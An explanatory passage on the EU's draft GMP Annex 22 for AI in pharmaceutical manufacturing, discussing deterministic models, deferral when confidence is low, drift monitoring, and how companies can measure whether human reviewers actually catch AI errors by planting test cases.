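The EU's guide to good manufacturing practice for medicines has a draft annex on AI, Annex 22, which covers AI models in tasks that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data reliability. Software that looks for particles or cracks in filled vials could be one example. The European Commission published the draft for comment in July 2025, and the consultation closed that October. The draft is not binding, so a manufacturer needs to check the guide's current version before relying on the details.

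For these critical tasks, the draft excludes generative AI and allows only models that do not learn during use and always give the same output for the same input. A model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the manufacturer must first know how well that process performs. Many plants that replace human inspectors have never measured how well those inspectors perform.

Under the draft, a model should also report its confidence where appropriate, and return "undecided" when confidence is too low. This is deferral if a person then judges the case. After installation, the manufacturer must monitor the model's performance and check whether new inputs still resemble those it tested the model on. The input check serves the same purpose as the drift alarms that Baitieva and colleagues suggested.

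Manufacturers are often tempted to test a model less thoroughly because an operator will make the final decision. The draft permits this if the manufacturer describes the operator's responsibility, keeps records, and monitors the operator's training and consistency as it would for any other manual process. Depending on the risk and how much testing the model has had, someone may need to review or test every output.

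### Whether the person has to catch errors

The AI Act requires competent overseers with the power to intervene, and it requires suppliers to state how accurate their systems are, but it does not explicitly require anyone to measure how many of the AI's errors the overseers catch. Similarly, the American railway waiver sets how often people must inspect the track but not what share of defects they must find. The draft annex comes closer to requiring evidence of how well people perform, because it treats the operator's performance as something to monitor.

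There are reasons not to require such evidence in every case. A small firm may see too few AI errors to measure anything, and planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. Besides detecting errors, people can hear a customer's explanation, stop a line when something unexpected happens, and take responsibility for a decision. For example, a rental employee who misses small dents may still be the right person to cancel an unfair charge.

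If a company keeps a person to catch the AI's errors, the person's detection rate is part of the safety case. Without measuring it, the company may test the AI less because it relies on the person, who may in turn check less because the AI seems reliable. Baggage screeners dismissed many true alarms even though they knew the detector's error rates, so training and authority alone don't prove that a person will catch the AI's errors.

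A company can run a basic test of its reviewers with little effort by planting errors in their normal work. Sixt, for example, could mix in reports with photographs from the wrong date. If a reviewer catches all of 14 planted errors, the company can be 95% confident that the reviewer catches more than 80% of errors of that kind. Showing a catch rate above 95% at the same confidence requires 59 out of 59. Reviewers should not know which reports are tests, and most of the reports should be correct, because someone who rejected everything would also catch every planted error.

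How regulators ask for this evidence can also affect how workers use the AI. A regulator might take a low override rate as a sign of automation bias, but a good AI would also produce one. If companies responded by monitoring each worker's override rate, Almog's results suggest that workers would follow correct advice less often. Requiring companies to report both the AI errors that workers caught and the correct answers they overruled would avoid rewarding disagreement for its own sake.
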